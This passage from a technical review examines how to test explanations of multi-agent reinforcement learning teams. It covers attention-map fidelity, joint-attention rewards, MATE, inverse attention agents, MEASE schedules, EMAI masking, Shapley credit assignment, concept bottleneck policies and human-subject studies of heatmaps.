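Kailas and colleagues calculate the measures at each timestep, then average them over timesteps and episodes. These averages can show that an explainer usually finds influential links, but not whether the influential link changes with the situation, which is what matters for a conditional strategy.

Suppose deleting agent 2's message changes agent 1's probability of waiting by 0.53 at the mouth of the corridor, where agent 1 spends a tenth of its time, and by 0.01 elsewhere. The average change is $0.1 \times 0.53 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.062$. For another agent, deleting the same message might change that probability by 0.062 everywhere. The two agents would have the same average fidelity, even though the first has learned to respond to its teammate mainly in one place and the second responds weakly all the time.

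To separate them, a researcher could choose the conditions in advance and report the fidelity of one fixed link in each:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+^{(j)}(c) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,|F_i(G^t) - F_i(G^t \setminus j)| \;\Big|\; c_t = c\,\Big]$$

Here $F_i$ is the output for agent $i$, $G^t \setminus j$ is the graph at time $t$ without the link from agent $j$ to agent $i$, and $c_t$ is the condition at that time. The same link has to be removed in every condition because an explainer might select different links across conditions, and a change in the score could then come from either the selection or the policy. Comparing this score with the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ in each condition would show whether attention rises and falls with the teammate's influence.

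As in any average over ordinary play, other circumstances also differ between the conditions. Researchers could avoid this in Blind Discovery, where the condition can be a single bit in the agent's input that shows whether it is close to the landmark. An agent that has not found the landmark should go towards a teammate that has, but an agent already close to it should stay there whatever the teammate reports. Researchers could keep all positions and velocities the same, set the agent's own bit to 0 or 1, and run each version with and without the teammate's message. Either value of the bit is plausible almost anywhere, because the agent doesn't know in advance where the landmark is.

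These four runs make the same comparison as the four scenes with and without the type C agent. The best output to record is how strongly the agent moves towards the teammate, counting movement away as negative, because a message that attracts the agent in one condition and repels it in the other could have the same absolute fidelity in both.

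## Changing attention during training

Kailas and colleagues penalised spread-out attention to make teams easier to explain. Other researchers change attention during training to make agents coordinate better, for example by rewarding them for attending to the same things. If the agents then behave differently, attention may be the reason, or the extra training signal may have helped in some other way. Researchers need well-chosen ablations (versions with one component removed) to distinguish between these explanations.

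### A reward for looking at the same place

Psychologists use the term joint attention for two people knowingly focusing on the same thing. Lee, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning*, turned the idea into a reward. Each of their agents sees the whole of a small grid world and processes it with four attention heads, which spread their weights over the grid cells. Averaging the heads gives a map $A_t^k$ for agent $k$ at step $t$. All agents then receive the same bonus:

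$$r_t^{\mathrm{JA}} = -\sum_j \sum_k \mathrm{JSD}(A_t^k \parallel A_t^j), \qquad \mathrm{JSD}(A \parallel B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(A \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(B \parallel M)$$

where $M$ is the average of the two maps. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical maps and, with natural logarithms, $\ln 2 = 0.693$ for maps with no overlap. Each agent maximises its ordinary reward plus $\beta r_t^{\mathrm{JA}}$. The factor $\beta$ rises from 0 to 0.01 over the first 200,000 training steps, because early attention maps are mostly noise. The agents never see one another's maps, so the bonus acts only through the reward.

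The bonus is small. The double sum counts each pair twice, so two agents whose maps never overlap lose $2 \times 0.693 \times 0.01 = 0.0139$ per step. At that rate, 72 steps with no overlap would cancel a reward of 1.

Three of the tasks require coordination. In Meetup, the agents have to gather at the same landmark. In ColorGather, they should all collect coins of one colour. In StagHunt, they can collect berries, which earn 1 point for whoever collects them, or catch stags, which earn 5 points for both agents. To catch a stag, one agent has to step onto it while the other stands next to it.

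Lee and colleagues compared their agents with MADDPG, whose critic receives every agent's information, and with independent agents that have no attention layer. Their most useful baseline has the same attention network but no bonus. Adding the bonus made no difference in ColorGather, where agents do well enough by going for the nearest coin, but it helped in Meetup. In StagHunt, all the baselines learned to collect only berries, while agents with the bonus learned to hunt the stag together.

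Lee and colleagues suggest that the bonus makes exploration more efficient. If two untrained agents each act on the stag in 5% of steps, independently of each other, they coincide in only 0.25% of steps. If they always act on it at the same time, they coincide in 5% of steps, twenty times as often. If so, agents might need the bonus only until they have caught a few stags. Setting $\beta$ back to 0 partway through training would test this.

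The published maps show both agents attending to the stag and the area around it. This only weakly supports the explanation, because the agents earned reward for matching their maps, and agents that hunt stags would probably attend to stags anyway.

### Would a random map have worked as well?

The baseline without the bonus rules out the network's design as the reason for the stag hunting, but it doesn't show that matching a partner's attention was what helped. In a fourth task, TaskList, an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and complete several other steps in order, alone. Novices placed beside a trained expert also learned this task faster with the bonus. So the bonus can speed up learning by directing agents to useful parts of the grid, even when there is nothing to coordinate.

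A result from visual question answering, where a network answers questions about images, gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Several methods had trained such networks to respond more to the image regions that people consider relevant, and accuracy had risen by 8 to 10 percentage points on a test designed to defeat guessing from the question alone. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions:

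| Regions the network learned to respond to | Test accuracy, first method | Test accuracy, second method |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Regions people consider relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions, redrawn throughout training | 48.1% | 49.2% |

A penalty that used no regions reached 48.9%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra losses worked by making the networks forget which answers were common in training. The networks trained on relevant regions responded to those regions somewhat more than the other networks did, but this did not contribute to the gain.

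The berry-picking agents in StagHunt may also have settled too early on an easy habit, and almost any disturbance might have broken it. A control could reward agents for matching a map recorded from a partner in another episode. If they still learned to hunt stags, the partner's current focus would be irrelevant. Lee and colleagues found similar performance with two other measures of the difference between maps, but both also reward agents for matching their current partner.

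A network can also satisfy an attention loss without using the attention. *Learning to Generate Grounded Visual Captions without Localization Supervision* (2019) reports that trying to force a captioning network's attention onto particular image regions improved neither the captions nor the measured accuracy of the attention. The researchers suspect that the caption-writing part of the network learned to stop relying on the attended region because the target regions were often wrong early in training. Lee and colleagues' agents are less able to bypass attention, since everything they see of the grid passes through it. But the bonus depends only on the average over four heads, so one head could carry the information for the next move while the others match the partner.

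### Partners from another training run

Agents that train together can learn to attend to the same thing, whatever it is, even an empty corner of the grid. MATE, a three-component method published in October 2026 in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, is designed to make shared attention useful to agents that have not trained together.

The first is other-play, an existing technique that relabels the environment separately for each agent in every episode. If the task is to pick the same card as a partner, each agent sees the cards in its own random order and colours, so a rule such as "always take the green one" stops working.

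MATE also gives each agent its partner's attention map from the previous step as an extra input, rearranged to fit the agent's own view.

The third component is a loss that ties attention to objects such as cards or apples, which a detector identifies during training. For agent $i$ at step $t$ it is

$$\ell_t^i = -\sum_e q_t^j(e)\,\log p_t^i(e)$$

where $j$ is the partner of agent $i$. Training uses the average of this loss over both agents and all steps of the episode. The distribution $p_t^i$ describes how agent $i$ divides its attention among the objects $e$. The target $q_t^j$ gives more weight to objects the partner will focus on soon. Suppose the partner focuses on the blue card now and on the red card from the next step onwards. With a discount of 0.9, the two cards have raw weights of 1 and 0.9, or 0.526 and 0.474 once they sum to 1. The loss therefore trains an agent to anticipate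 its partner's focus, using a map that is always one step old.

Because $p_t^i$ covers only objects, the loss controls how attention is divided among them, not how much they receive in total. An agent with weights of 0.3 and 0.1 on two apples has the same loss as one with 0.03 and 0.01.

The researchers tested MATE in three two-player games. In the Card Alignment Game, the agents have seven steps to settle on one of five cards, then choose privately and earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. In Level-Based Foraging, both agents must work together to load each of the eight apples on a grid. In the third game, a layout of the cooking game OvercookedV2, only one agent knows the recipe.

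| Game | Plain agents, own partner | Plain agents, unfamiliar partner | MATE, own partner | MATE, unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card Alignment | near 1 | about 0.2 | 0.872 ± 0.008 | 0.823 ± 0.010 |
| Foraging | 0.356 ± 0.057 | 0.229 ± 0.068 | 0.460 ± 0.002 | 0.446 ± 0.003 |
| OvercookedV2 | 167.6 ± 8.3 | 104.2 ± 17.8 | 143.3 ± 1.4 | 132.2 ± 3.0 |

The figures after ± are standard errors, and the scores with unfamiliar partners come from cross-play between training runs. The card game gives the clearest result, because MATE agents match unfamiliar partners 82% of the time, compared with 20% for two random choices among five cards.

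The cooking result is much less certain. With unfamiliar partners, other-play alone scored 116.8 ± 10.9, and a method that encourages varied actions during training scored 125.3 ± 14.4. MATE's leads of 15.4 and 6.9 points are about 1.4 and 0.5 times their standard errors. The 12 training runs also make only six separate pairs. Attention has limited scope in this layout because the agents' fields of view overlap in 262 of 400 steps, and in those steps they share an average of 11 of 50 cells.

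### What removing each component shows

The researchers also retested Lee and colleagues' bonus in the card game. However large the bonus, agents matched their own partners perfectly but matched partners from other runs only by chance. The same was true of MATE without other-play, even though its agents still shared their attention maps and still had the loss that ties attention to cards. Heatmaps can therefore be misleading. Two agents that always pick green could both focus on the same card and then choose it, just as full MATE agents do, and the difference would show only when they were paired with partners from other runs.

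Without the partner's map, MATE's performance fell to chance. This was almost inevitable, because each agent otherwise observes only its own shuffled cards and whether it is time to choose, so the map is its only information about what the partner intends.

Removing the loss is more informative. The agents could still see each other's maps but matched only by chance, so access to a partner's attention was not enough. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* attributes this to the lack of grounding in objects. However, the loss also pulls an agent's attention towards its partner's future focus, and removing it takes away both effects. Another version could reward attention to any single card, whatever the partner does. If agents trained with that version also matched strangers, grounding would be the part that matters.

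The researchers ran these ablations only in the card game, where the loss has a weight of 0.25. In the two larger games its weight is 0.0001, the smallest value they tried, while the term that encourages varied actions has a weight of at least 0.01. I doubt that such a weak loss explains much of the improvement in those games, but removing it would show whether it does.

The card game provides strong evidence that one agent's attention map affects the other agent's choice, so the map is in effect a message. The reward also favours maps that predict an agent's own choice, because a misleading map causes a mismatch. Agents with ordinary training have no such incentive, so the reliability of MATE's maps is little evidence that theirs are reliable. Even in MATE, a map can predict an agent's choice without showing how the network computed it.

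### Inferring what a teammate attends to

MATE agents receive their partner's map directly, which is impossible with a human partner. Long, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Attention Agents for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained agents to infer it. Each agent divides its attention among goals, such as landmarks or other agents, and training has three phases:

1. An agent learns to play with ordinary attention over its goals. This version is called Self-Att.
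2. A second network, the inverse attention network, learns to reproduce the agent's attention weights from its observations, which include its previous action.
3. The agent applies this network to its teammates' observations and learns to adjust its own weights in response.

The last step has the form

$$\tilde w_i = U\big(w_i,\ \hat w_j\big)$$

where $w_i$ are the agent's original weights, $\hat w_j$ are the weights it infers for teammate $j$, and $U$ is a single layer. At first $U$ ignores the teammate, so phase three starts from the behaviour of a Self-Att agent.

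Long and colleagues randomly mixed agents trained with different methods. In Spread, where three agents should cover three landmarks, inverse attention agents scored 404, Self-Att agents 284 and agents trained with MAPPO, a standard multi-agent form of PPO, 32. In a competitive game, inverse attention pursuers scored only slightly higher than Self-Att pursuers (110.2 versus 107.9). They note that agents infer attention only for their own type, so the method should help most when teammates have to cooperate.

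Five people also played alongside the agents, in five roles. The table gives the average rewards:

| Role | MAPPO agents | Self-Att agents | Inverse attention agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 16.8 | 272.0 | 332.3 | 115.9 |
| Adversary, wolf | 81.5 | 197.4 | 286.9 | 188.4 |
| Adversary, sheep | −48.8 | −8.0 | −0.8 | −15.3 |
| Grassland, wolf | 49.3 | 197.9 | 185.7 | 132.9 |
| Grassland, sheep | −20.8 | 9.8 | 20.3 | −30.5 |

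Inverse attention agents scored highest in four of the five roles. But the first three columns are the agents' own rewards, and the last combines people's rewards across all kinds of partner. An agent that takes a landmark before the human gets there would also score well. Judging cooperation requires knowing how well people did with each kind of agent.

Self-Att is the natural ablation because it omits the inference step, but according to the appendix, it also lacks the teammates' past actions and observations that inverse attention agents receive. An agent might benefit from this information without inferring anyone's attention. Giving it to a Self-Att agent through an ordinary layer would separate the effect of the information from the effect of the inference.

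Long and colleagues also report that the inverse network identifies the most heavily weighted goal with nearly 100% accuracy. They tested this on Self-Att agents, whose weights are a function of the same observations the inverse network receives, so the network only had to copy that function. Human players and MAPPO agents have no such weights to infer, so the network instead estimates what the agent itself would attend to in their place. This estimate may be a good guess about where they are heading, but it doesn't measure their attention.

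### Agents that predict their own attention

Some researchers train agents to predict their own attention, following a neuroscience theory that the brain keeps a simplified model of its attention, called an attention schema. In Liu, Bolotta and colleagues' *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023), a recurrent network learns to predict the output of an agent's attention layer and can also switch off individual attention weights. The researchers tested it on teams that had to avoid ghosts or clean a maze, and over ten seeds they found "marginal advantages" over four other designs. The switch worked better on the attention weights than on the attention layer's output or the agent's actions. It also worked better than having no switch, which suggests that self-prediction alone does not account for the gain.

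Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether training a network to predict its own attention makes that attention easier for other networks to interpret. One network had to distinguish another's real attention maps from shuffled ones. It was right 80.9% of the time when both networks had this training and 52.8% when neither did, with chance at 50%. Training the network that produced the maps had the larger effect, with accuracy at 70.6% when only that network was trained this way and 54.6% when only the judging network was.

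The switch may explain this as well. It sets some attention weights to exactly zero, and shuffling a map with a regular pattern of zeros could leave obvious traces. Testing a version with the switch but without self-prediction would show whether the switch alone is enough to explain the result.

Farrell and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train pairs of networks to colour in an image without choosing the same pixels. Over the course of training, pairs with attention schemas earned an average reward of 2.04 per image, mixed pairs 1.91 and pairs without schemas 1.76. The number of overlapping pixels fell by only 6%, from 57.8 to 54.5. To check whether a more complex network was better at everything, the researchers trained both kinds on a second image-classification task and found no significant difference. That is a sensible control for the map-reading experiment, but it doesn't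 rule out an advantage in reinforcement learning unrelated to predicting a partner.

### Testing whether the response depends on the situation

Most of these experiments report only average scores, which can't show whether agents learned a conditional strategy. Lee and colleagues came closest to testing this when they took the best agents from StagHunt and removed all the stags. An agent with a good conditional strategy should hunt when there are stags and gather berries when there are none. But without stags, the agents trained with the bonus did worse than a baseline that had only ever learned to gather berries. They may have switched strategies incompletely, or they may have had less practice gathering berries.

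MATE would allow a much more direct test, because the agent receives its partner's attention map as an ordinary input. A researcher could pause a card game just before the final choice, keep the agent's memory and cards unchanged, and replace the partner's map with one that highlights another card. If the agent's choice changes to match the new map, it depends on the partner's attention in that situation. Repeating this at each of the seven earlier steps would show how late in the game the partner's map can still change the agent's choice.

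Picking the same card is also an easier kind of coordination than yielding. Motokawa and Sugawara's type B agent has to notice that a rival is targeting the near triangle and then go for the other one, so a reward for shared focus could discourage this. The MATE paper mentions division of labour as future work.

Inverse attention agents already face this problem in Spread, where two agents at the same landmark leave another landmark uncovered. Examining their layer $U$ could show how they solve it. Suppose the layer subtracts half of a teammate's inferred weight on each landmark from the agent's own weight. If the agent has weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two landmarks and its teammate has 0.9 and 0.1, the agent ends up with 0.15 and 0.35 and switches to favouring the second landmark. If the teammate has 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the agent ends up with 0.55 and −0.05 and still favours the first.

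A single linear layer could encode a yielding rule in a handful of learned numbers, provided the goals appear in the same order for both agents. Negative entries between matching landmarks would indicate that agents avoid each other, and positive ones that they follow each other. But the layer applies the same adjustment everywhere. If an agent should yield to a teammate in one part of the map and ignore it in another, the difference has to come from the weights that enter the layer or from later layers.

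## Checks against behaviour and human readers

It is easy to explain a heatmap after the fact, but evidence from outside the network can show that the explanation is wrong. If a map is thought to show an agent waiting for its teammate, recordings of many episodes should show the agent waiting, and people who have studied the map should be better at predicting when it will wait than people who haven't.

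Researchers seldom collect such evidence. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual practice as making maps for a single trained agent in a few states and judging them by eye. Atrey and colleagues found only three experiments in their survey, and one of those consisted of more saliency maps from further runs of the game. Several methods explain teams without using attention, so their results could serve as an independent check.

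### Turning recorded battles into a schedule

Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *MEASE*, extract rules for "when to do what" from recordings of trained teams. They recorded 1,000 episodes in each of four scenarios. In one of them, four siege tanks cross a small StarCraft map and defeat an enemy force. The method has three main steps:

1. A memory network groups similar events (who acted, what they did and when) and then groups similar sequences of events. For the tanks, it reduced 37,647 events to 8,012 event patterns and 48 episode patterns.
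2. The method divides the episode into short intervals and averages the remembered events in each.
3. It keeps only actions that at least two agents take in the same interval, and merges repetitions.

In the resulting schedule, the tanks move west, spread north and south in steps 4 to 6, move west again and advance at step 10. From step 13 they concentrate their fire on enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3, in that order.

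Wai and colleagues then had the tanks follow the schedule instead of the policy, in ten runs of 1,000 episodes. They also tried three altered schedules:

| What controls the tanks | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 93.7% ± 3.4 |
| Extracted schedule | 93.2% ± 1.1 |
| Schedule with west and north instead of south and north at step 4 | 88.1% ± 1.2 |
| Schedule with north and west instead of west at step 8 | 69.9% ± 2.0 |
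| Schedule without spreading out | 19.8% ± 3.9 |

(The paper's abstract describes the result as 93% of the original performance, but 93% is the schedule's win rate. Relative to the policy, it performs at over 99%.)

This shows that a fixed list of timed moves is enough to win nearly all of these battles. The "when" in the rules is a time, and no rule depends on where the enemies are or how much health a tank has left. The fixed moves probably work because one battle is much like the next. Wai and colleagues rate the scenario's randomness as low.

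The replay doesn't show why the network chose those moves. Suppose the network spreads the tanks out whenever an enemy comes within ten cells. If an enemy always comes that close at step 4, the rule "spread out at step 4" reproduces the behaviour, although the network never uses the clock. The two rules would produce different moves if an enemy started farther away. The altered schedules can't distinguish the rules either, because they test what the battle requires without involving the network.

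Replaying a policy's actions as a blind schedule could still be a useful control in studies of attention. If the policy keeps winning from varied starting positions and the schedule doesn't, the policy must be responding to what it observes, and there is a conditional strategy for a heatmap to explain. Wai and colleagues don't report such a replay for their other environment, a physics simulator where object positions are random.

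A similar win rate also does not guarantee similar behaviour. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues warn in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* that team rewards alone can hide how agents behave. Counting how often the schedule and the policy choose the same move would be a stricter test.

The third step of MEASE is also poorly suited to studying how agents give way. It records how many agents take an action, but not which ones. One of the other scenarios has only two agents, so the filter keeps only moves that both make in the same interval. If one agent stepped aside for the other, the explanation would omit it.

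### Finding the agents that the reward depends on

Instead of summarising what a team did, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, look for the agents whose actions matter most to the reward. Their method, EMAI, trains a "masking agent" for each member of the team. At every step $t$, masking agent $i$ either leaves its team member alone ($a^m_{t,i} = 0$) or replaces that member's action with a random one ($a^m_{t,i} = 1$). The masking agents learn to minimise

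$$\big|J(\pi) - J(\pi^\theta)\big|$$

while earning a bonus of $\beta\sum_i a^m_{t,i}$ at each step. Here $J(\pi)$ is the team's expected reward when nobody interferes, which Chen and colleagues estimate from 500 episodes, and $J(\pi^\theta)$ is its expected reward under the masking. The masking agents thus randomise as many actions as they can without changing the reward much. The less likely they are to randomise an agent, the more important it is.

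Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on three StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two navigation tasks. At each step they randomised the action of the agent that EMAI ranked highest, and compared the effect with that of randomising an agent picked by chance:

$$\mathrm{RRD} = \frac{|R_e - R_o|}{|R_r - R_o|}$$

$R_o$ is the undisturbed reward, $R_e$ is the reward when the explanation's choice is randomised, and $R_r$ is the reward when a choice made by chance is randomised. A score of 1 means that the explanation is no better than chance. EMAI scored highest on all seven tasks, by 11% to 118% over the three methods it was compared with. In the largest battle, with 27 marines against 30, those three methods scored close to 1 or below it.

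EMAI has an advantage here because it trains on almost the same thing that the test measures, as GNNExplainer did in the deletion tests on message links. In a second experiment, less closely tied to EMAI's training, Chen and colleagues added noise to the chosen agent's observations. In the largest battle, the reward fell by 1.41 with EMAI's choices and by 0.48 with the best competitor's. They also replaced the chosen agents' actions with ones from successful episodes. This raised the reward most with EMAI's choices on every task, although the results varied a lot between episodes.

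In the football example, EMAI picks out the player with the ball, then the one who receives the pass and finally the one who shoots. These choices are sensible, but a random action by the player with the ball is likely to lose the ball whether or not that player coordinates with anyone. Importance in this sense therefore partly measures how much damage an agent could do from its current position.

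### Dividing credit between agents

An agent's importance also depends on whether another agent could do its job. Suppose agent A has to go through a door to earn the team a reward of 12, and either B or C can hold the door open. If only one of them acts randomly, the other holds the door and the team loses nothing. B and C therefore each seem unimportant when tested one at a time, even though the team fails if neither holds the door.

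The Shapley value, which Beechey and colleagues apply to an agent's inputs, deals with this when the players are the agents themselves. Let $v(S)$ be the reward when the agents in group $S$ follow their policies and the rest act randomly. For a team $N$ of $n$ agents, the value of agent $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

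This is again an average over joining orders, and three agents can join in six different orders. If random actions never open the door or get anyone through it, A adds 12 in the four orders where it isn't first, and B adds 12 only in the order A, B, C.

| Agent | Reward lost if only this agent acts randomly | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

The Shapley values add up to the whole reward and give B and C equal credit. Under EMAI's objective, the masking agents lose nothing by randomising either B or C and earn a bonus for doing so, but they must leave the other alone. They would probably learn to randomise only one of the two, so that door-holder would look dispensable and the other important, even though they are interchangeable.

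*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) combines Shapley values with a causal model, learned from recorded play, of how the agents' actions affect the outcome. The method predicts what would have happened if an agent had acted randomly and the other agents had responded. It then estimates Shapley values from sampled groups of agents, computes a "synergy index" for the team and generates a short explanation in plain language.

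The evidence for MACIE is much weaker than for EMAI. Weinberg tested MACIE on 90 episodes from four small environments with two or three agents each. The agents followed greedy rules with preset skill levels, so they had no learned coordination to explain. In a two-agent grid game, the more skilled agent did receive the higher value (5.33 against 4.87). But in a traffic-light task, the results list negative values for all three agents, while the discussion describes them as positive.

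The synergy index has a more serious problem. It is

$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{Y_{\text{team}} - \sum_i Y_i}{\max\big(Y_{\text{team}},\ \sum_i Y_i\big)}$$

where $Y_i$ is the outcome when only agent $i$ follows its policy. In a navigation task with penalties, the team's outcome was −73.4 and the index was 0.461, which Weinberg interprets as the team performing 46% better than the sum of its members. Solving the formula for that sum gives −50.3, so the team actually did worse. Whenever both quantities are negative, the denominator is negative too and the index has the wrong sign.

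EMAI is therefore the better-supported method for trained teams, and it gives a separate score at every step. Shapley values are fairer to agents that can replace each other, but calculating them exactly for 27 marines would require the outcomes of $2^{27}$ (about 134 million) groups. Sampling groups is the obvious remedy for large teams. MACIE's tests didn't need it, because they used teams of three, which have only eight possible groups, and Weinberg sampled 12.

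### Forcing decisions through named concepts

Concept bottleneck policies get closer to an agent's reasons by changing how the agent is built. Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues, in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, presented them at a workshop in 2022, and Grupen's thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), gives the full account. The policy has two parts:

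$$\hat c_i = f_i(o_i), \qquad a_i \sim \pi_i^{\mathrm{act}}(\cdot \mid \hat c_i)$$

The first part of the policy estimates a list of concepts $\hat c_i$ from the observation $o_i$, such as a teammate's position or whether it is carrying soup. The second part chooses the action from that list alone. Training minimises $L_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda L_C$, where $L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss and $L_C$ penalises wrong concept estimates. After training, a researcher can overwrite a single concept and measure how much reward the team loses.

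Grupen trained pairs of agents to cook in a kitchen with a full set of ingredients and tools on each side. In some pairs, one agent brought tomatoes to the pot while the other delivered the soup. In others, each agent worked alone on its own side. Overwriting everything the agents estimated about their teammates drastically reduced the reward for pairs that split the work, but not for pairs that worked separately. In another kitchen, where the agents had to pass items across a counter that separated them, the reward fell to nearly zero for every pair.

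Grupen then overwrote the concepts one at a time, and only the teammate's orientation made a difference. The reward fell even when the substitute was the orientation estimate the agent produced most often in normal play, which makes it less likely that the network was just confused by an unfamiliar value. Agents trained without orientation as a concept depended instead on whether their teammate was carrying soup. This suggests that a team may rely on one narrow signal, and that which signal it uses depends on the concepts the designer provides.

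Even with named concepts, an effect on reward is easy to misread. In a game where some agents clean a river so that fruit can grow, a comparison of all the interventions indicated that agent 1 used the orientation of agent 4, which did the cleaning, to decide when to go for the fruit. When overwriting concepts removed that information, agent 1 collided with agent 2, which happened to be nearby. The two agents moved closer together and both their rewards fell, which could be mistaken for evidence that they had been coordinating.

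Agents may still be coordinating when overwriting a concept makes no difference. For example, two cooks who always keep to their own sides may have learned a convention that doesn't require them to monitor each other.

The design has several costs:

- Someone has to choose the concepts by hand, and training needs the correct value of each one, which a simulator can supply more easily than the real world.
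- The weight $\lambda$ needs tuning. Rewards matched those of ordinary policies up to 0.5 and declined above 0.75. At 5 or more, they collapsed to zero in all environments except the basic kitchen.
- The estimates can carry extra information. Replacing them with the true values slightly lowered the reward, so agents had probably encoded something besides the concepts.
- Like the entropy penalty, the design can't explain an existing team without retraining it.

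*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar design in which an expert can overwrite wrong concept estimates while the agents are running. It also reports faster and more stable training.

For conditional strategies, the most informative experiment would record the agent's next move rather than the reward. In Motokawa and Sugawara's object collection game, the two concepts could be the quarter of the map and the type of the nearby agent. Overwriting each concept separately and then both together, in the same scene, would show whether the agent's response to a rival depends on the quarter.

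### What each method would find in one delivery

MEASE describes what a team did at each moment, while EMAI and MACIE estimate whose actions the reward depended on. People read a heatmap as showing what an agent responded to. Of the other methods, only concept bottleneck policies test this directly.

Suppose agent 1 has to carry a parcel through one of two doors, and agent 2 stands idle in front of the left one. Agent 1 goes through the right door, and agent 1's heatmap highlights agent 2. Agent 1 may have gone right because agent 2 blocked the left door, or it may always go right.

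| Check | If agent 1 avoids the blocked door | If agent 1 always goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heatmap | high weight on agent 2 | high weight on agent 2 |
| Replaying the recorded moves | parcel arrives | parcel arrives |
| Random action by agent 2 at the moment of choice | no loss | no loss |
| Random action by agent 1 at the moment of choice | some loss | some loss |
| Telling agent 1 that agent 2 is at the right door | goes left | still goes right |

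The random-action test makes agent 2 look unimportant, which seems to contradict the heatmap. If agent 1 avoids the blocked door, both results are correct, because agent 2 influenced the choice through its position, not its actions. If agent 1 always goes right, the usual interpretation of the heatmap is wrong, but neither replaying moves nor randomising actions would show this. Only the test in the last row distinguishes the two cases. For a policy without named concepts, moving agent 2 to the other door would also distinguish them.

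### Do heatmaps help people predict actions?

Even an accurate explanation may be of little use to the people who read it. Researchers can test whether it helps by hiding an agent's next move and asking people to predict it, but many studies ask for opinions instead. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), for example, participants answered yes or no to whether a saliency map was reasonable and fitted their own understanding. Participants could answer yes because a map confirmed a misconception. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises the common preference for self-reported ratings and calls for measures of what people do with an explanation.

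Studies of single agents have had mixed results. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two agents playing Breakout, one of which relied on hint dots planted on the screen. Without saliency maps, 68% thought this agent mainly used the ball, while with the maps, 68% correctly named the dots. The maps helped, but the students were identifying a planted flaw, which is easier than predicting a particular move.

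The maps helped less when people had to predict behaviour. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that saliency maps and plain screenshots were equally helpful for predicting what a Pac-Man agent would do. It suggests that maps might be more useful when the screen alone misleads people.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) divided 124 people into four groups that watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the types of reward the agent expected, one saw both and one saw neither. Only the group with both understood the agent significantly better than the group with neither. A saliency map shows which objects matter but not what the agent expects to gain or lose from them, which may be why people needed the bars too.

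Participants in that study also had to predict which of four quadrants the agent would attack. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, reanalysed these predictions and proposed giving partial credit based on the value the agent assigns to each action. If an agent values going left at 5.0 and going right at 4.9, a person who predicts it will go right has understood more than all-or-nothing scoring would suggest. This matters for predicting whether an agent will yield, because the values of yielding and not yielding may be close.

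For teams, no published study seems to have tested whether heatmaps help people predict what the agents will do. The studies that come closest measure other things:

- Chen and colleagues showed 36 people replays with the important agents marked. For EMAI, 75% said the markings were closer to human intuition and 58% found them helpful for spotting flaws in a strategy.
- Wai and colleagues had 31 people watch ten episodes each, with and without MEASE's explanations. Median ratings for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5. One question asked whether the explanation was accurate, which viewers could judge only against the visible moves.
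- In *MARLens* (2024), ten traffic-engineering students tried out a visual tool for examining traffic-light agents and rated it favourably.

Other forms of explanation have passed more demanding tests. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) gave people diagrams of which agents completed which tasks and in what order, along with written answers to questions such as why two agents didn't do a task. In two studies, with 20 and 21 people, these explanations significantly improved participants' answers to questions about the team. When recordings leave the order of two tasks open, the written answers use "may" to show that one might be needed before the other, an uncertainty that a heatmap can't express. In their earlier paper, *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they also counted correct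 answers when comparing charts with animations.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) also asked people to predict an agent's next move, but gave them written explanations instead of heatmaps. The agent was one of two searching a disaster site together, and participants predicted more accurately with the explanations. The instructions asked for the next move "according to the explanation", so the result partly reflects how clearly the text indicated that move.

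Matched scenes would suit a study of whether heatmaps help people predict an agent's behaviour. One group could see the type B agent's view and its position on the map, and a second group could see the same with the attention weights added. Both would predict whether the agent yields, in scenes from every quarter and with different teammates. A third group could get heatmaps from the wrong scenes, to check that any improvement comes from the weights and not from looking at the picture for longer.
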